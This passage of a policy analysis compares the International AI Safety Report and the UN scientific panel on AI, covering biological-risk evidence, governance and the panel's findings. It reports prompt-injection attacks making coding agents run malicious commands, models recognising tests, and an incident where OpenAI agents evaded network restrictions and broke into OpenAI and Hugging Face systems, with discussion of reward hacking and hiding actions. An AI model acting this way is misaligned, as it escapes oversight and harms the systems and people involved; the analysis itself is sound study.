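| May 2024 | No clear current threat, and no clear evidence that AI helps more than the internet | A few studies with mixed results | "Insufficient" public research to judge the next generation of models |
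| January 2025 | AI adds to the risk by helping both novices and experts | OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, whose plans usually scored above those of people with PhDs | Credibility of the risk still under "substantial debate" |
| October 2025 | AI "could soon" help users develop such weapons | More tests, mostly by developers, some of whom could not rule out help to novices | Evidence "limited and contested" |
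| February 2026 | AI may give substantially more help than the internet alone, but the effect on overall risk is unclear | A company's comparison of people with and without AI | "Substantial uncertainty"; larger studies needed |

Concern has grown since 2024, though not steadily. The October 2025 wording is weaker than January's, even though the models had improved in between. The evidence on novices also did not fully support the January conclusion. Bengio cited tests in which AI helped novices draw up plans faster, but OpenAI had not assessed o1's usefulness to novices, and nobody had published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI guidance.

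The 2026 conclusion is based on a comparison between people using AI without its usual safeguards and people using only the internet. This is better evidence for this question than a quiz score, but the participants worked on stand-in tasks, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues point out that those studies were small, may have used unrepresentative participants and quickly became outdated as models improved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped fund another study of novices but had not reported its results when the edition appeared.

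On this risk, the International AI Safety Report expresses doubt in ordinary words rather than on a fixed scale like the IPCC's confidence levels. Without such a scale, a reader cannot tell whether "limited and contested" means more or less confidence than "mixed", or whether the wording was softer in October 2025 because the writers had changed their minds or because someone else wrote it.

### The evidence dilemma

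Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they had no definitive evidence that the models would help novices but could not rule it out. Governments face a similar choice, which the report calls the evidence dilemma. Bengio writes in the 2025 edition that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

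This problem has partial solutions. Some companies and governments are developing early warning systems and rules that trigger a pre-agreed measure when new evidence of a risk appears. Others would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which moves the burden of producing evidence from governments to companies.

The wording treats the two mistakes evenly, but how much harm each does varies from case to case. A government can repeal a needless testing rule, even if slowly, but it can do little about a dangerous capability in a model that people have already been free to download. The dilemma therefore supports acting on risks of that kind earlier than the evidence would normally justify. Governments can more safely wait on slower effects, such as changes in employment. The writers leave this judgment to governments, as their rules require. The UN Panel, which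 Bengio co-chairs, restated the dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Objections and replies

The guest list for Bletchley determined which countries sit on the panel. About two-thirds of the 30 countries were high-income, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were from Africa. The panel has added no country since. The writing team is even less geographically diverse. In 2026, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing was the only writer to list an organisation outside Europe and North America. The team has instead broadened its pool of outside reviewers, which in 2026 included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. Reviewers can correct a draft, but they have much less influence than writers over which questions it covers.

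Another complaint is that Britain set the procedures alone. It published them, owns the copyright and houses much of the secretariat. The UK government (2025) replied that the chair and the panel had agreed the procedures. The procedures called for a review before further reports, but by July 2025 the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) had recorded only changes to the list of panel members.

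The lack of confidential data is harder to fix. The writers review published research and have no power to demand information from companies or intelligence agencies. Much of the evidence on biological weapons is classified, and researchers who test the risk directly may break security laws or treaties. When o3 appeared, Bengio had OpenAI's test scores but no public information on how the model performed in real use. Readers can check the findings because the sources are open, and the writers identify what is missing in sections on "evidence gaps", but governments still can't tell from the report whether the secret evidence would change its conclusions.

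Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded the only dissent in the interim report. Seoighe found its tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights. The interim report did state that nothing about AI's future was inevitable, and the next edition moved a similar message into its key findings. The request for wider coverage was less successful, since the 2026 edition narrowed its scope. Neither later full report has a section for differing views. Without published comments, it is unclear whether the panel agreed more or its members stopped asking for their objections to be printed.

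The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. It had a nominee on the panel for the first two reports and is the only country to have dropped off the panel. American opposition could not hold up publication, as it could have under a consensus rule like the IPCC's. The report also kept its American expertise, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write it and the main American AI companies reviewed it. But it lost a formal link to the government with the most direct power over those companies, which is a serious loss for a report that relies on persuasion. The same government also opposed the UN Panel.

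### The next edition

In early 2025, Britain confirmed Bengio as chair for that year and promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* still named the British government as the commissioner and the AI Security Institute as home to the secretariat.

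As of December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a permanent host, a budget or a date for a third full edition. If the report keeps to its yearly schedule, that edition is due in early 2027. The newest AI models in the current biology chapter date from 2025, so a delay would leave governments relying on evidence about systems that developers have already replaced.

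## How the UN scientific panel on AI was set up and what it has published

The UN Panel has a permanent institutional base, which the Bengio-led report still lacks. It has 40 members from 37 countries and must report every year. Governments have less control over its text than over an IPCC summary, partly because they could not agree on their role.

### From a recommendation to 40 appointments

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of technologists and academics how the world should govern AI, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says this advisory body spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion and concluded that the discussion lacked a scientific basis. In 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific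 panel. That September, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. In it they agreed to create a panel and to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's reports.

Negotiators then spent several months on the details. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote.

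The consensus ended when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. After an open call for candidates, Guterres proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them the following week by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed. This objection is weak against the panel itself, which cannot make or recommend rules, but it has more force against the wider UN process that the panel informs.

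Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the UN Panel anyway. China and Germany also have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Eight members come from Africa, whereas only three African countries have a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the Bengio-led report.

### The argument over independence

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations and later described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, and they wanted a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

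Both sides had good reasons. Governments that help to set the questions are more likely to use the answers, and a country with few AI researchers has little other influence over an expert panel. But governments that can guide the panel can also put pressure on it, including those with the most to gain from a mild report. The outcome is closer to what the richer countries wanted. Governments appoint the members and may give the panel new tasks, but no standing council of governments supervises it.

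Governments disagreed less about keeping technology companies at a distance. They also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, because UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donor money. Oweke reports that member states wanted the secretariat to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI, rather than be left to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. Vague rules may have helped the UN Panel start quickly, but they leave outsiders without a fixed standard for judging it. If members disagree about a finding, they may also have to argue about the procedure.

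### The rules governments did agree

Members serve three-year terms, and the first term ends on 11 February 2029. They act in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They review existing research and must produce an annual report that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive. They can also produce thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Neither the UN nor its member governments approve the text.

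The panel may not deal with military AI, a limit that negotiators tightened during drafting. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) excluded military uses only from the scope of the resolution. By July, the draft also applied the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and negotiators kept that wording. The panel therefore cannot take up the subject on its own initiative, as researchers in 2019 had hoped an AI panel would. It interprets the limit as excluding even chemical and biological misuse where the military is involved, although a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen could presumably help an army too.

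Company employees are a harder problem. Oweke counts four members, one in ten, whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. They know about systems that outsiders rarely see, and they are too few to outvote the other members. But members who promise to refuse instructions can still go easy on the company that pays them. The panel's first report lists each member's country but not their employer, so readers cannot tell from it which four these are. Publishing members' interests alongside the findings, and saying who stepped aside from which discussion, would do much to solve this.

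A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the panel has not addressed its independence from either industry or states. This criticism is fairer about industry than about states, where it is too strong given the members' promise and the absence of government approval.

### Staff and money

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, coordinates the secretariat through the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which member states had hesitated to rely on. The first report credits nine rapporteurs from other UN agencies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and three people from the United Nations University who helped with drafting. These three answer to the panel on content and to their university on administration.

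Before the panel had any members, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, possibly including money from technology firms. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. None of them is an AI company, which is reassuring, but the panel has said it could not have done its work without these four, so losing one or two would hurt it. Reliance on small and voluntary contributions had already hurt the Global Partnership on AI.

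### A first report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue. Its members did most of the work in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They settled for broad consensus instead of agreement on every point.

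Because the panel worked quickly, its report could include recent evidence, with charts of AI test scores that run into the spring of 2026, only weeks before publication. The speed also meant forgoing outside review. The panel describes no round of comments from other experts and places wider consultation after publication, when it would help with later reports.

The report contains some mistakes that a reviewer might have caught. The panel writes that AI tools have improved education where teachers were well prepared, but it cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. The governance chapter refers readers to a section on market concentration for information about testing AI. These mistakes are small in a work with almost 400 references and don't undermine the main findings. But they suggest that nobody had time to check every source, and a government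 official relying on a single sentence couldn't tell whether it was reliable.

### What the panel found

The central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel drew on evidence from many fields:

| Subject | Evidence the panel cites |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
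| Safety testing | Companies largely design the tests for their own models, and some models may recognise when they are being tested |
| Concentration | In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13 |
| Jobs | Employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect |
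| Security | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Language | Machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |

The capability figures were soon out of date. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that a model with access to tools scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

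The findings on jobs and language will probably stay relevant for longer, and they show what a broad panel adds. The American and Danish results suggest that AI's effects on work depend on a country's institutions as well as on the technology. The panel makes a similar point about health, which is more useful to a health ministry than another test score. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it prevented blindness because a network of clinics could already treat the people it identified.

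The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether faster work on individual tasks will add up to growth across whole economies
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI raises the risk of chemical or biological attacks by groups other than states
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
- what effects the global supply chain for AI has
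- whether the rules and voluntary codes that already exist make any difference
- how people's everyday use of AI affects society over time

The panel deserves credit for listing these questions, because several are the ones governments most want answered. The entry on weapons is less careful than the others. It begins with "Studies show" that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but it cites no studies there. The Bengio-led report had examined the same question five months earlier and explained why the studies were hard to interpret.

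Elsewhere the panel comes close to recommending policy. It writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, which many governments would dispute. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI companies and governments, and suggests that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. The members may have reached these views unprompted, but a panel with UN staff and a UN host should take particular care to set out the alternatives when it sees promise in UN solutions.

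### The missing developers

The UN panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who make them. Salvaggio traced this wording through earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI by reference to "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union restored "designed" in its AI Act the next year, and the UN panel then left out both "designed" and any mention of objectives.

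Salvaggio connects the change to Bengio's concern with AI systems that behave in ways their designers do not expect. That connection is hard to establish for a text agreed by 40 people, especially since the OECD had already removed the mention of humans from its own definition. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". The definition still matters because legislators borrow definitions, as the EU did from the OECD. A law that copied this one would start from a definition that mentions nobody who could be held responsible. Adding that people design, train and deploy these systems would not make the panel any less neutral.

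### A brief on a single incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Members had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules, so they evidently changed their plans in response to these events. At the end of September, the panel's website listed no other brief.

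Their account of what happened relied on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. They then used wider research to explain how training can produce such behaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task its developers intended.

They defined loss of control as the point at which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. They separately considered how the same mechanisms might play out in more capable agents. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but they did not find that uncertainty reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

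The panel kept its account of what happened separate from its outlook, so readers can accept the account even if they dispute the outlook. This is good practice that other assessments could copy, because one incident can prove that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it will happen.

The panel was less careful in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which journalists and ministers are more likely to read than the brief. It offered two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver one was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel then declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to draw from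 one case, even with other research behind it.

Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel published this one as an "advance unedited version" about two months after the incident ended. It promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions available, so readers will at least see what changes. Accepting less scrutiny for the sake of speed seems reasonable for an account of a recent event, but it would be a poor choice for a brief on a subject such as child safety, where a mistake would do more harm than a few months' delay.

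### Misalignment or negligence

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that studying such incidents is valuable but think the panel drew the wrong lesson. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that anyone who gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules should expect harmful shortcuts. They wanted the panel to focus on who built and deployed the system and what incentives those people had to be careful.

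Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. Its members explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices". This explanation, which came two months after Salvaggio's criticism, at least acknowledged the companies' role. But the panel then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. Tucker and colleagues are right that this attributes a motive, which a record of an agent's written output cannot establish.

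Their main argument is less convincing. OpenAI had also built restrictions, and the agents got around them, so it is odd to say that only the company failed. Careless engineering and misaligned training can both have contributed, and they need different remedies. A better-secured test environment would have stopped these agents without changing what they were trying to do.

Tucker and colleagues say that existing liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without appealing to disputed catastrophes. The panel did discuss liability, pointing out that courts would struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. Courts may soon have to face the first two questions, because California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California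 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### What governments have done with the findings

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and more than 30 of the panel's 40 members planned to attend (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Delegates had less than a week to read the report. The panel published the executive summary in all six UN languages. Although it had just criticised AI for neglecting most of the world's languages, its website offered the full text only in English and French, which gave some delegations more time to prepare than others.

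The September brief appeared as world leaders gathered in New York. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, which brought the panel's work to the Council even though the panel's mandate does not cover military matters.

On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In July he had urged leaders to act on the panel's evidence, but he chose the panel's members and has wanted international AI governance since at least 2023. His call is therefore weak evidence that the panel has changed anyone's mind. Stronger evidence would be a government that had opposed or ignored international AI governance citing the panel's findings as its reason for acting.

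The panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If governments adopt Guterres's timetable, they will receive the report about halfway through their negotiations.
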